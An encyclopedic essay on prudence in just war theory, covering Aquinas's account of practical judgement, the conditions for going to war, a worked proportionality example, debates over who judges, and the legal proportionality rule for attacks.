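# Prudential judgement in just war theory and the delegation of military decisions

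## What prudence means in just war thought

Just war theory is moral thought about when a political community may go to war and how it may fight. Its Western form developed within Christian theology, notably in the work of Augustine (fifth century) and Thomas Aquinas (thirteenth), and philosophers, lawyers and military academies now use it in largely secular terms. Some of its rules forbid an act whatever it might achieve, while others require a judgement about whether a war, a strike or another month of fighting is worth the harm and loss it will cause. Writers in the tradition call the ability to make such judgements well prudence. They count it as a virtue, and they have generally assumed that a particular person exercises it and answers for the result. Armed forces today spread this work across analysts, lawyers, staff officers, fixed procedures and, increasingly, software. How much of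 it a commander can delegate depends largely on what prudent judgement involves.

### The conditions of a just war

Aquinas asked three things of a just war: legitimate authority, a just cause and an upright intention. Virtually every later account refers to that formula, as Gregory Reichberg observes in *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* (2017). Later writers lengthened it. A standard modern list for *jus ad bellum*, the conditions under which resort to war is just, runs as follows:

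- legitimate authority: the people who decide on war have the standing to do so;
- just cause: they are answering a grave wrong, typically an armed attack;
- right intention: they fight for that cause and do not use it as a cover;
- last resort: no peaceful alternative still has a fair chance of working;
- reasonable prospect of success: they do not fight when they are very unlikely to achieve the just aim;
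- proportionality: the harm of the war is not excessive for the good they seek.

The rules for conduct within a war, *jus in bello*, are fewer. Fighters may not deliberately attack civilians. The harm of each attack must be proportionate to the good it is meant to achieve. Each attack must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful option would achieve enough of the same good.

The ban on deliberately killing civilians is the clearest case of an outright prohibition. James Valpiani, in *In Defense of the Common Good* (2018), a thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, describes Philocrates, the Athenian commander whose troops slaughtered the surrendered men of Melos and sold the women and children into slavery. He did it to discourage revolt elsewhere in the empire. Under a rule of this kind, it doesn't matter whether the massacre had that effect, and nobody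 applying the rule has to estimate anything.

The Christian tradition is usually read as holding that civilian deaths a commander foresees but does not intend should be avoided if at all possible, and are sometimes a tragic but necessary part of a just war. Daniel Weiss sets out this reading in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent* (2017), but argues that Aquinas is an exception. Under this rule, someone has to judge when it is possible to avoid such deaths and when they are necessary.

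Proportionality, necessity, prospect of success and last resort all work this way, each requiring a forecast and then a comparison. A government can nearly always send one more envoy, so last resort cannot mean that nothing remains to try. Someone has to decide whether the next attempt is promising enough to justify the delay, and how much the delay will harm the people under attack. Authority, cause and intention fit the division less neatly. They do not involve weighing harms against benefits, but it can take judgement to tell whether a government meets them, and philosophers disagree about who is entitled to make that judgement.

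### Aquinas on deciding well

For Aquinas, prudence is right reason applied to action, a phrase he takes from Aristotle. He explains it in the sixteen articles of *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae* available online at New Advent.

Reasoning about action requires deliberation because, unlike geometry, it has no fixed method for reaching a result. Actions are also always particular, so a prudent person has to know both the general principles and the situation in front of her, and see how the principles apply to it. Aquinas concedes that no human mind can grasp the unlimited variety of situations. But experience reduces them to a manageable number of things that usually happen, and he thinks that is enough for human purposes.

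Thomas Hibbs, in *The Revival of Prudence*, explains why longer rules can't replace prudence. He cites Aquinas's example of the precept that one should return goods held for someone else. Following it is usually right but occasionally harmful, and each added qualification gives the precept another way to fail. Hibbs also points to a regress, since a rule for deciding which rules apply would need a further rule to determine when it applied. At some point a person has to look at the case and see what matters in it. Even under an absolute ban on deliberately killing civilians, which leaves nothing to weigh, a soldier still has to recognise that the man on the roof is a civilian.

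Aquinas also limits prudence to questions of means. What he calls natural reason supplies the basic ends of a good life, along with principles such as that one should do evil to no man. Deliberation starts from these ends and principles, so a commander cannot invoke prudence to override them.

Within those limits, a prudent decision involves three acts. Taking counsel means finding out what the options are and where each would lead. Judging means reaching a verdict on those findings. Commanding means applying that verdict to action, and Aquinas ranks it as the chief act because it lies closest to the purpose of practical reasoning. Command in this sense includes giving orders to others, but a person also commands herself when she moves from judging what should be done to doing it.

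Aquinas supports the ranking by comparing prudence with craft. A craftsman who spoils a piece on purpose is a better craftsman than one who spoils it by mistake, because his judgement is sound. But a person who knows the right course and deliberately takes another fails worse in prudence than one who misjudges. Suppose a general reads the reports correctly and concludes that tomorrow's assault will fail with heavy losses, but lets it go ahead because cancelling would embarrass him. He has done two of the three acts well, yet on Aquinas's account he is more imprudent than a colleague who honestly misread the same reports.

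Hibbs lists the vices that Aquinas pairs with each of these acts. Precipitation is acting without proper counsel, often because one is unwilling to learn from anyone. Inconsideration is neglecting what a sound judgement depends on. Inconstancy is failing to hold to a course one has judged good. It is disputed whether an organisation can give the counsel to some of its members and the judgement to others.

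### What a prudent commander needs

Aquinas next describes what a person needs to do all this. *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition) lists eight "parts" of prudence, meaning the ingredients that a complete act of prudence requires. Memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness and reason concern knowledge, while foresight, circumspection and caution concern applying it. His examples are mostly domestic, but several of the parts apply well to a military headquarters.

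Memory matters because in uncertain affairs a person can go only by what happens in most cases, which she learns from experience. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady opens his chapter *Justice with Prudence* (2007) with two rules of war that Field Marshal Montgomery claimed to have developed: don't march on Moscow, and don't fight with your land army on the mainland of Asia. These rules are memory in Aquinas's sense, a summary of past experience that is usually right but can't prove what will happen in the next case.

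Aquinas uses "docility" to mean readiness to learn from others, without the meekness the word now suggests in English. He thinks everyone needs it, including the learned, because no one person can consider every side of a practical matter, especially in a short time. In the historical sequel to *Military Command as Moral Prudence*, Reed Bonadonna, a former Marine infantry officer who taught ethics at the US Merchant Marine Academy, criticises the American general Mark Clark for lacking docility. He grants that Clark was a brilliant organiser and planner, but says that in Italy Clark kept repeating the same tactics despite heavy casualties and would not listen to subordinates.

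Foresight is the principal part of prudence and gives the virtue its name, since *prudentia* comes from *providentia*. It means directing present actions towards something distant. Circumspection is checking whether a means that is good in itself suits the circumstances. Aquinas's example is that showing affection normally wins affection, but not from someone who suspects flattery. Similarly, a show of force that would deter a confident opponent may look like the start of an attack to a frightened one. Caution is needed because good and evil are mixed in practical affairs, and an evil can look like a good. Shrewdness, the knack of making a quick and lucky guess, is also useful because a person must sometimes act without warning. For other cases, Aquinas repeats Aristotle's advice to take counsel slowly and carry it out quickly.

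### Why generalship is more than an art

Aquinas devotes a short article to military command, *Whether military prudence should be reckoned a part of prudence*. He starts from a natural objection, that warfare seems to be an art, in the old sense of a skill such as building, and Aristotle had distinguished art from prudence. Art concerns things made, such as a house or a knife, while prudence concerns things done, and the quality of a deed depends partly on the person who does it.

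Aquinas accepts part of the objection. He says war is an art insofar as it has rules for the right use of arms and horses, but belongs to prudence insofar as it serves the common good. Merchants and craftsmen have no special kind of prudence because they work for private profit, whereas soldiers protect the whole community. Courage matters in the fighting itself, but directing it calls for prudence, especially from the commander-in-chief.

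Uncertainty alone cannot explain why war ranks above the arts, because Aquinas notes that medicine and navigation are also uncertain and require counsel, yet he counts them as arts. The difference lies in the end. Victory is a particular end, and a man who reasons well towards it is, in the New Advent text, prudent in warfare but not prudent without qualification. He belongs with the prudent businessman and the prudent sailor, whose prudence Aquinas calls true but imperfect.

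In *Thomas Aquinas on Military Prudence* (2010), Reichberg infers from Aquinas's article on military prudence that command involves more than a morally neutral skill aimed only at victory. He reads the article as an extension of Aquinas's theory of just war, so that a commander's concern for justice continues during the fighting and prudence guides her in the confusion of battle. This reading is attractive, and it might also explain why Aquinas could leave proportionality and prospect of success out of his three conditions for just war, since a prudent commander would attend to them anyway. But the article is only a few paragraphs long and mentions neither, so much of the theory has to come from what Aquinas says about prudence in general.

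The common good here is wider than national advantage. In *The Irony of Just War* (2018), a review essay that covers Reichberg's book, Cian O'Driscoll notes that Aquinas defines war as a rupture of peace. On this view, just war protects and restores a peace that someone has already broken, so a general who wins in a way that makes any later peace impossible has failed at his job. In his review of Reichberg's *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace*, G. Scott Davis praises the half that places war among the virtues but objects to the half that moves towards a legal model, because he thinks legal language is foreign to Aquinas and possibly corrosive of virtue. If Davis is right, a commander who treats the conditions as a checklist may satisfy every item and still lack what Aquinas was asking for.

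Erwin Rommel is a good example of skill without prudence. Bonadonna describes his North African campaign as skilful but reckless, because Rommel pursued the offensive when German strategy should have been defensive. In the historian Douglas Porch's judgement, German interests called for "stalemate, not victory". Aquinas's account supports a more serious charge. Rommel was fighting a war of aggression, and Aquinas calls the clever pursuit of an evil end false prudence, giving the example of a "prudent robber". A well-judged defensive campaign would have corrected Rommel's strategic error, but it would still have served a war of aggression.

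### Prudence, caution and self-interest

In everyday English, "prudent" has come to mean careful, often on one's own behalf. Philosophers add to the confusion by calling reasons of self-interest "prudential". The German philosopher Josef Pieper, whom Hibbs quotes, complained that his contemporaries took prudence to mean "timorous, small-minded self-preservation".

Prudence in just war thought is broader than its modern senses of caution and self-interest. Caution is only one of its eight parts. Aquinas argues against those who confined prudence to a person's own good, and he calls the kind concerned with the good of the community political prudence. Bonadonna adds in the earlier of his two articles, *Military Command as Moral Prudence* (The Strategy Bridge), that military prudence has already accepted the unavoidable hazards of war. A government that abandons an ally because helping looks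 dangerous may be acting cautiously but imprudently.

Coady uses prudence in something close to the older sense when he groups together the conditions of *jus ad bellum* that are more concerned with it. These conditions deal with expectations and consequences and how to balance them. Just war thinkers reject utilitarianism, the view that consequences alone settle what is right, but Coady calls it foolish to infer, as some readers do, that they cannot care about consequences at all. In *Justice with Prudence*, he writes that they differ from utilitarians in refusing to treat the assessment of consequences as the whole task of moral thinking. The prudential conditions are therefore moral conditions, because a government that starts a hopeless war wrongs the people it sends to die as well as judging badly.

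People below the head of government also exercise prudence. Aquinas compares the ruler's prudence to a master craft and the subject's to a handicraft. Bonadonna gives an example from the fact-based book and series *Band of Brothers*. Late in the Second World War, the American officer Dick Winters received an order to repeat the previous night's patrol, which had lost one soldier and brought back two German enlisted prisoners. He told his men to stay behind the wire and reported the patrol as completed. Bonadonna treats this as prudent weighing, and the weighing looks sound. Aquinas would probably have been less comfortable with the false report, since he counts cunning and deceit among the vices that people mistake for prudence.

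### Judging by the evidence and by the facts

Good decisions can end badly, and philosophers use two standards to keep the decision and its outcome apart. An evidence-relative judgement assesses an act by what the agent had reason to believe. A fact-relative judgement assesses it by what in fact happened. For example:

A commander has good, independent reports that a warehouse holds only enemy ammunition, and she orders a strike on it. Forty civilians are sheltering inside. The strike is proportionate given her evidence but not given the facts.

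An imprudent decision can also turn out well, as when a commander bombs the same warehouse on a rumour and, by luck, kills no civilians.

Whether a decision is prudent depends on the evidence available to the person making it, so it would make little sense to call a commander imprudent for missing something that no one could have seen. Aquinas comes close to this view in the *Summa Theologica* when he separates evils that occur often, which a person can anticipate, from evils that occur rarely and by chance, which are too many for anyone to guard against.

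This excuse is limited, because what a commander had reason to believe includes what she would have learned by asking. If she skipped counsel or dismissed a subordinate's doubts about the warehouse, she is responsible for having too little evidence. The distinction also bears on verdicts like the one on Rommel. A historian knows how the campaign ended, but it is fair to judge Rommel only by what he could have known at the time about his supplies and about what Germany needed from the theatre.

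Aquinas thinks prudence helps somewhat even with surprises that nobody can foresee, because a person can prepare in a general way and so suffer less from them. For a commander, that might mean holding back a reserve or preferring an attack she can still call off.

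## Deciding whether a war is worth its cost

The decision to start a war calls for especially slow deliberation because a government can seldom end a war alone, whereas a commander can often call off an attack. The government has to state its just aim, define success, list the alternatives, forecast the harms and chance of success of each, compare them, and decide. Mistakes in the early steps undermine the later ones. For example, if ministers never settle what success means, nobody can estimate the chance of achieving it.

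### Saying what success would be

The aim of a war has to come from its just cause. A country under invasion may fight to expel the invader, but it may be unclear whether holding the capital while losing a province would count as success. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) did much to revive just war theory, wrote that a just war is morally urgent to win but that it is not always clear what winning is.

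O'Driscoll (2019), in *Nobody wins the victory taboo in just war theory*, complains that Walzer took the point no further and that most later theorists avoid it. They write about how wars "end" instead of how anyone wins them. The usual condition about a war's prospects refers to "success", which they rarely define, and when they write about justice after war, they tend to start by assuming that the just side has already won.

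He grants that they have some excuse, since armies have measured victory in different ways. Greek cities judged it by whether they had driven the enemy from the field, while later states have used captured capitals, body counts, regime change, and popular support. In 1991 a coalition routed the Iraqi army, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and observers called the victory hollow. In 2003 a second coalition removed him, and the fighting went on for years. Talk of victory can also encourage people to pursue it regardless of the harm.

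O'Driscoll wants theorists to use the word anyway. He starts from the Prussian strategist Clausewitz's advice that no one should start a war without knowing what victory would consist of and how to obtain it. He combines this with Erasmus's advice that Christian princes should count the true cost of a war and ask whether its object would be worth that much even if they were certain to win. Proportionality already requires this comparison, but a government can superficially compare "benefits" with "costs" without ever describing the state of affairs it is fighting for. O'Driscoll's proposal would make that harder.

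A war's chance of success can depend heavily on how success is defined. Public Discourse (2023) argued that Ukraine's defence against Russia met the condition because, if success meant survival, Ukraine had already succeeded. Someone who defined success as recovering all the occupied territory would have given a lower estimate from the same military facts. Both definitions are legitimate, but a government has to choose one before it estimates the odds. Otherwise, it can make nearly any war look promising by lowering the standard.

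Britain's aim in Libya changed during the fighting. In March 2011 it joined a bombing campaign, under a United Nations mandate, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. By October the rebels had overthrown and killed him. Lord Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, later told a House of Commons inquiry that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other" as people realised that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting the regime (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*).

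The committee reported in September 2016 that the prime minister, David Cameron, had let a limited intervention become an "opportunist policy of regime change" without a coherent plan for what came next, according to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*. The Nation's *The UK’s Devastating New Report on NATO’s Regime-Change War in Libya* cites the report's finding that by 20 March, after French air attacks, Gaddafi's forces had already retreated 40 miles from Benghazi, the city the intervention was meant to save. The government rejected the committee's findings about the basis for intervening. In Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepts that a desire to protect civilians drove the policy at first, but denies that ministers understood what it implied, including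 the collapse of the Libyan state.

Richards may well have been right that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi ruled. In that case the aim was to remove him, and the government should have forecast the cost of doing so from the start. If the aim was only to relieve Benghazi, the campaign had largely achieved it within days, and the government needed to make a fresh decision before going further. Judging that a few weeks of air strikes are worth their cost doesn't establish that overthrowing a state is worth its cost.

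### Which goods and harms count

Once a government knows what it hopes to achieve, it has to decide which consequences to weigh. The simplest approach is to weigh all of them. James Turner Johnson, a historian of the just war tradition, holds that a war's total good must outweigh its total evil, and the philosopher Douglas Lackey would allow a war for a just cause unless it did much more harm than good.

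Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, thinks both count too many benefits in a war's favour. Suppose a country with a just cause is also in a recession that war would end, as the Second World War ended the Depression. That benefit can't help to justify killing people. Neither can the scientific research a war might speed up, or the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training. Hurka counts only the goods involved in achieving the war's just causes. Jeff McMahan's *Proportionality And Just Cause* (2014) gives a plainer reason for some restriction. An aggressor's benefit from achieving his wrongful ends clearly cannot offset what his victims suffer.

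Hurka then widens the rule a little. Following McMahan and Robert McKim, he calls a cause sufficient if it could justify war by itself, as resisting an invasion could. A contributing cause could not justify war by itself, but it becomes a legitimate further aim once a sufficient cause exists. On his view, the possibility that Iraq might use its weapons in future did not alone justify attacking it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, disarming it became a legitimate aim and counted as a benefit in judging whether the 1991 war was proportionate. Similarly, he thinks the Taliban's treatment of women would not alone have justified invading Afghanistan, but improving those women's lives counted in favour of a war that already had a sufficient cause. He compares this to criminal sentencing, where a court may not imprison a man merely because he is likely to offend, but may consider the danger he poses once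 he has committed a crime.

Even a good of the right kind counts in a war's favour only if it comes from achieving the war's aims. For a time, the 1991 Gulf War seemed likely to help settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, because it had brought Western and Arab states together in a coalition. Hurka would not count that benefit, since it would have come from building the coalition.

No such restriction applies to harms. Damage to the world economy counts against a war, even though a boost to the world economy doesn't count in its favour. Obstructed research and the pain of the soldiers who fight also count against it. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that philosophers have overlooked one of the most certain of these harms, the psychological injury that a government's own soldiers suffer from combat and killing.

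Hurka admits that his account has one large gap. It doesn't settle how much weight to give harms that depend on somebody else's wrongful choice, as many of a war's harms do. Suppose a country's successful defence against aggression prompts two other neighbours to arm and eventually fight each other. Hurka doubts that their war should weigh heavily against the defence. But if other people's wrongdoing always cancelled a government's responsibility, proportionality would forbid almost nothing, since an aggressor always acts wrongly by resisting. NATO could then justifiably have gone to war over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that nuclear war would follow, and blamed Moscow for all the deaths. Hurka finds that very hard to accept. He considers several intermediate positions but finds no decisive argument for any of them, so two careful people could apply his rule to the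 same forecast and reach different verdicts.

### Comparing war with the alternatives

Hurka thinks a government applying the condition of last resort should assess each alternative as it would assess war, by the relevant good it might achieve, how likely it is to succeed, and what happens if it fails. A failed negotiation may give the enemy time to dig in and make the eventual war bloodier. The government should consider only alternatives that pursue the just cause. The 1991 Gulf War would have been wrong if there had been a less destructive way to get Iraq out of Kuwait, but not merely because the money could have done more good as development aid in Africa.

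Hurka measures each option against a baseline of doing nothing. Doing nothing after an invasion may not bring back the earlier peace, because an aggressor who keeps some of his gains has learned that he can gain by invading. Mellow, whom Hurka cites on this point, argues that the baseline also needs moral qualifications. Without them, a government that would otherwise have starved a population with a blockade could present a bombing campaign as a way of saving lives, although it had no right to impose the blockade either.

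Hurka thinks the separate condition about prospects of success is unnecessary if proportionality takes account of probabilities. A war with no chance of achieving its aim does harm for no benefit, and one with a small chance does too much expected harm for its expected good. He also treats last resort as a comparative form of proportionality, though he stresses in *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka 2014) that the two conditions can give different verdicts. A war may do enough good to justify its harm and still be avoidable, or it may be the only way to achieve something too minor to justify that harm.

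Suzanne Uniacke opposes merging necessity and proportionality. In a reply to the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, she imagines smashing a car window to rescue children from the heat. Using someone's valuable antique war club would be proportionate, because children matter more than a club. It would still be wrong if a brick would work as well, because the damage to the club would be unnecessary. She argues that necessity mainly concerns what will work, while proportionality compares the value of what one saves with the value of what one destroys. A government that merges the two may fail to consider one of them.

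*Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (Uniacke 2014) defends the prevailing view that a person may fight off an attacker even when she will probably lose, but a state may not fight a war on such odds. Uniacke traces this difference to the nature of political authority and responsibility. If Uniacke is right, there is a reason to require a reasonable prospect of success in war that adding up expected harms does not capture.

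In a hypothetical case, a government can order 200 conscripts on a mission with a 5 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people. If the mission fails, all 200 will die. On average it saves 500 lives and loses 190, so it easily passes a test of expected harm, yet there is a 95 per cent chance that the conscripts will die without saving anyone. Volunteers might accept that risk for themselves, but it is much less clear that a government may impose it on people who have to obey.

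Gerald Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, makes a similar point about soldiers in a discussion of Ukraine. He argues that a leader's courage doesn't entitle her to sacrifice soldiers' and civilians' lives for a cause she has almost no chance of winning. War differs from a boxing match, he says, because soldiers fight under orders and civilians die alongside them. This is his reply to the natural complaint that a rule against hopeless wars seems to favour bullies, since the stronger the aggressor, the less right anyone has to resist.

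### A worked example

Suppose a powerful neighbour invades a small country, whose government can submit, accept a negotiated partition or fight. The government's staff forecast the deaths from each choice. They count only people who are not liable to be killed, meaning people who have not lost their right to life through their own conduct. They include civilians on both sides and the country's own soldiers, but not enemy soldiers who are responsible for the unjust attack.

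Submission would lead to the loss of 30,000 such lives, because the occupier would carry out reprisals and purges. Partition would lead to the loss of 8,000. War would lead to the loss of 12,000 if it succeeded and 50,000 if it failed. The expected loss from war is the average of these last two figures, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure.

| Option | Calculation | Expected deaths |
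|---|---|---|
| Submission | none needed | 30,000 |
| Negotiated partition | none needed | 8,000 |
| War with a 60% chance of success | 0.6 × 12,000 + 0.4 × 50,000 | 27,200 |
| War with a 50% chance of success | 0.5 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 50,000 | 31,000 |

War and submission are equally deadly when the war's chance of success is about 53 per cent. War is less deadly at 60 per cent and more deadly at 50. Few intelligence staffs could tell those two chances apart before a war, so the comparison depends on a difference too small to measure reliably.

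Partition is less deadly than war at either estimate. No forecast of victory could change that, because even a war certain to succeed would kill 12,000 people. A government that compared war only with submission would argue about the odds of victory and overlook partition, the most important option.

The partition figure also depends on a forecast, because the neighbour might break the agreement. Suppose that would force the country to fight from a worse position, and 50,000 people would die in all. Partition would then be worse than a war with a 60 per cent chance of success if the agreement had less than about a 54 per cent chance of lasting. The government therefore needs to know how far it can trust the neighbour at least as much as it needs to know the military odds.

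Decisions about whom to count can also change the result, even if nothing about the battlefield changes. Many enemy soldiers may be conscripts who had little choice about fighting. If the staff decided that 4,000 of those who would die in either outcome were not liable, the cost of war at 60 per cent would rise to 31,200, and war would no longer be better than submission.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

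The most obvious omission from a comparison of deaths is political independence, which is why most countries resist invasion. Philosophers examine its value through the problem of bloodless invasion, in which an aggressor wants only territory and control and promises to kill nobody if the victim surrenders. Surrender would then cause no deaths, so a comparison of deaths could never favour war, yet most people think the victim may fight.

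Lang finds it hard to say whether permanent subjugation is bad enough to justify lethal resistance. A person may not kill a thief to keep a wallet, and probably may not kill someone to reach the polling station. Losing democracy for good is much worse than missing one vote, and every citizen would lose it, but a war would also kill many people. He gives more weight to the self-respect that people lose under lasting domination. He also points out that an aggressor willing to kill for control has given nobody a reason to trust his promise of restraint.

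The example does at least show that choosing war at 60 per cent over partition means accepting 19,200 more expected deaths. A government that prefers war has to believe that preserving independence, together with any deterrent effect on future aggression, is worth that many lives. No formula can settle this, but ministers who have seen the figure can't ignore those deaths.

The table also omits wounded and displaced people, and it does not distinguish civilians whom the government's own bombs would kill from civilians whom the occupier would murder, although many people think a government is more directly responsible for the first. An average also does not show the worst case. The war with 27,200 expected deaths has a 40 per cent chance of causing 50,000. A cautious ruler might give that outcome extra weight, particularly if the country could not recover from it.

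### How sure a ruler must be

Thomas de Vio, the sixteenth-century cardinal and commentator on Aquinas known as Cajetan, held that a prince who starts a war should be morally certain of victory, meaning as certain as human affairs allow. Otherwise the prince exposes his own people to losses greater than anything he could gain for them. Cajetan compared him to a judge, who would act wrongly if he tried to arrest a criminal without enough force to do it.

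The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez answered him in a disputation on war that appeared in 1621. He argued that certainty of that kind is almost impossible to attain, that a state may suffer by waiting for it, and that requiring it would mean a weaker prince could never justly go to war against a stronger one. Suárez instead asked the prince to become as certain as he can and then weigh the hope of victory against the risk of loss. Victory should be more likely than defeat, or at least as likely, with some allowance for how badly the state needs the war. If defeat is more likely, the prince should almost always avoid an offensive war, but he should still attempt a defensive one because it is a necessity, not a choice.

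Suárez's standard is more usable, and Cajetan's would rule out both wars in the table. But the exception for defensive wars is too hasty, because whether such a war is necessary depends on the alternatives. The invaded country in the example has an alternative that would kill far fewer people.

*Moral Certitude and the Iran War*, a First Things essay on the 2026 American war with Iran, separates two judgements that people often confuse. A government should be certain that its adversary has given it just cause, but it cannot be equally certain that war will leave things better than before, because that depends on future events. The essay illustrates the difference with Britain's guarantee to Poland in 1939. Helping Poland was plainly a good purpose, but some people think the guarantee was imprudent because it hastened the war and left Britain less time to arm.

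The essay argues that Iran's forty-seven years of attacks, assassination plots and support for armed proxies give just cause for war, but it treats the war's prudence as far less certain. The points it lists in the war's favour are a weaker Iranian military, few American casualties and the prospect of keeping nuclear weapons from the regime. The points against are the suffering of Iranians, the loss of oil supplies to other countries, and hatred that might lead to future attacks. It concludes that reasonable people can accept that the cause is just and still question the war.

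The distinction is sound, but much of the argument depends on the claim about just cause. Under Hurka's rule, preventing Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons could count in the war's favour only if something else already justified fighting. Past attacks might provide that justification, but a critic could accept the whole history and still deny that it amounted to a sufficient cause in 2026. The essay's point about uncertainty can also be used against the war. Nobody can be certain of the outcome, which explains why a government may act without certainty but doesn't show that this government had good enough evidence to act.

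### Who judges

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, an official summary of doctrine, sets out strict conditions for military defence in paragraph 2309. The aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain, and other means must have proved impractical or ineffective. There must also be serious prospects of success, and the use of arms must not produce evils graver than the one it removes. The paragraph, as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*, assigns evaluation of these conditions to "the prudential judgment of those who have responsibility for the common good".

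The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey defended a similar division of labour in the 1960s. In *Who Speaks for the Church?* (1967), he argued that churches should clarify moral principles and leave particular policies to the officials who must answer for them. The Catholic writer George Weigel went further in his January 2003 essay *Moral Clarity in a Time of War*, published shortly before the American invasion of Iraq. He wrote that public office carries a charism, or spiritual gift, of political discernment that bishops and other religious leaders don't share.

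Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, replied in a lecture that October. He saw political wisdom as a virtue that people acquire by practice, so holding office does not guarantee it. He also worried that a state that decides alone to go to war is judging its own cause, and he wanted international institutions to take part in the assessment. Williams's position seems stronger, at least on Aquinas's terms. Aquinas thought rulers especially needed prudence, but he never suggested that they received it on taking office, and he expected even the learned to take counsel from others.

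A more practical argument for leaving the decision to officials is that they have better information. First Things argues, in the case of Iran, that private citizens do not see the daily intelligence briefings and so can seldom judge whether a president's decision was prudent. This deserves some weight, but secret information can also mislead the people who rely on it. Governments went to war in Iraq in 2003 partly on secret intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. The parliamentary report on Libya, which The Nation quotes, concluded that accurate intelligence had not informed that intervention either. People can also answer some of the relevant questions without secret information, such as whether a government has a plan for after victory.

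It is also unclear who has "responsibility for the common good" in a democracy. Cécile Fabre (2025), in *Ours to question why*, notes how heavily members of parliament relied on moral language when they debated Iraq in March 2003. Douglas Hogg, arguing against deployment, told the House of Commons that he did not think any of the usual characteristics of a just war had been satisfied. Hogg was not a minister, but he was exercising the kind of judgement that paragraph 2309 describes. Somebody has to make the final decision and should answer for it, but others may still criticise it. A ruler who hears no outside criticism lacks part of the counsel that prudence requires.

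### Whether the theory is outdated

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. In paragraph 192, he calls just war theory "outdated" and complains that people have too often used it to defend wars of every sort. He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

It isn't clear how much this rejects. According to National Catholic Register, Leo also told a journalist that just war is a very complex problem to talk about today, and that the nuclear age requires us to re-evaluate the whole concept of war. The Register also quotes Cardinal Michael Czerny, a senior Vatican official, who said that the right to self-defence remains but that it is "impossible to justify a war". Czerny's two claims are hard to reconcile, since a country defending itself against an invading army is fighting a war.

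Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University, says in Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026) that the pope hasn't rejected the just war tradition. She says he had recently argued that the Iran war failed the tradition's criteria, as many American bishops also did. On her account, he wants something like "just war theory plus", which would keep the old criteria but stop governments from using them to rush towards force. The encyclical adds criteria for automated weapons.

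In *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Charles Stimson (2026) answers that the abuse of a doctrine doesn't refute it. The remedy for counterfeit money, he says, is to enforce standards, not abolish money. But he welcomes the warning that leaders can use "just war" to bless a policy they have already chosen.

Stimson's reply is correct but limited, and the reservation supports it. A government that fights only in self-defence still has to ask whether resistance can succeed, whether there is another way, and whether the result will be worth the deaths. Those are the conditions in paragraph 2309, which is itself about defence. But the reservation does threaten the older idea of war as punishment for wrongdoing. First Things calls that idea central to Augustine and Aquinas and denies that Catholic teaching ever limited just war to defence.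 If only self-defence "in the strictest sense" can justify war, a long record of past attacks will not be enough to justify a new one, however favourable the forecasts.

### How the judgement fails

Overconfidence is among the most common failures of judgement. In *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), the philosopher Ned Dobos asks whether states should maintain armed forces at all. He argues that one danger of having them is that leaders will misjudge when to use them, in part because they overrate their chances of winning. In the worked example, a government that believes its chance is 60 per cent when it is really 50 will fight a war it should have rejected even if the only alternative was submission.

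Both sides can also be overconfident at once. If each government thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of defeating the other, at least one must be wrong, and neither can tell which from its own briefings. A government could check its estimate by asking what the enemy's staff must believe to accept war on the same facts. They may be reckless, or they may know something about their own army that the first government does not.

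Excessive faith in peace can be as damaging. First Things notes that some states have clung to imaginary prospects of peace and failed to provide for their own survival. In the example, a government would make this mistake if it signed the partition because of its estimated death toll of 8,000, without asking how likely the neighbour is to keep to it.

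## Weighing an attack against civilian harm

Once a war is under way, commanders repeatedly make the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale. For example, a commander may have to decide whether destroying an ammunition depot near a block of flats is worth the lives of the civilians who will probably die. The chance to attack the depot may last only an afternoon, whereas a government may have months to decide whether to fight. The law is also more specific here, because a treaty sets out what the commander must compare.

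### The legal rule and the moral one

Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a rule of proportionality.

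The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the rule evidence-relative, so it applies to the commander's forecast. Broude and Levy (2019) point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that people who investigate a strike afterwards must also judge it by the information available at the time. The phrase "concrete and direct" excludes remote or speculative advantages, such as a general hope that the enemy will lose heart.

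On the ordinary meaning of "excessive" in the treaty, a commander may still attack when the military advantage and the civilian harm seem about equal, or when she can't tell which is greater. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa 2022) paraphrases the legal test more strictly, as requiring the advantage to outweigh the harm.

Article 57 adds precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

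McMahan's moral version of the rule is broader than the legal one, which considers only harm to civilians. As Chapa summarises it, an attack is proportionate only if the good it will achieve is greater than the harm it will do, when each is given its proper moral weight. McMahan applies a narrow test to harm to people who are liable to some harm and a wide test to harm to people who are not, so harm to soldiers can also count. Because he gives no weight to an aggressor's wrongful gains, an aggressor can hardly ever kill civilians proportionately on his view.

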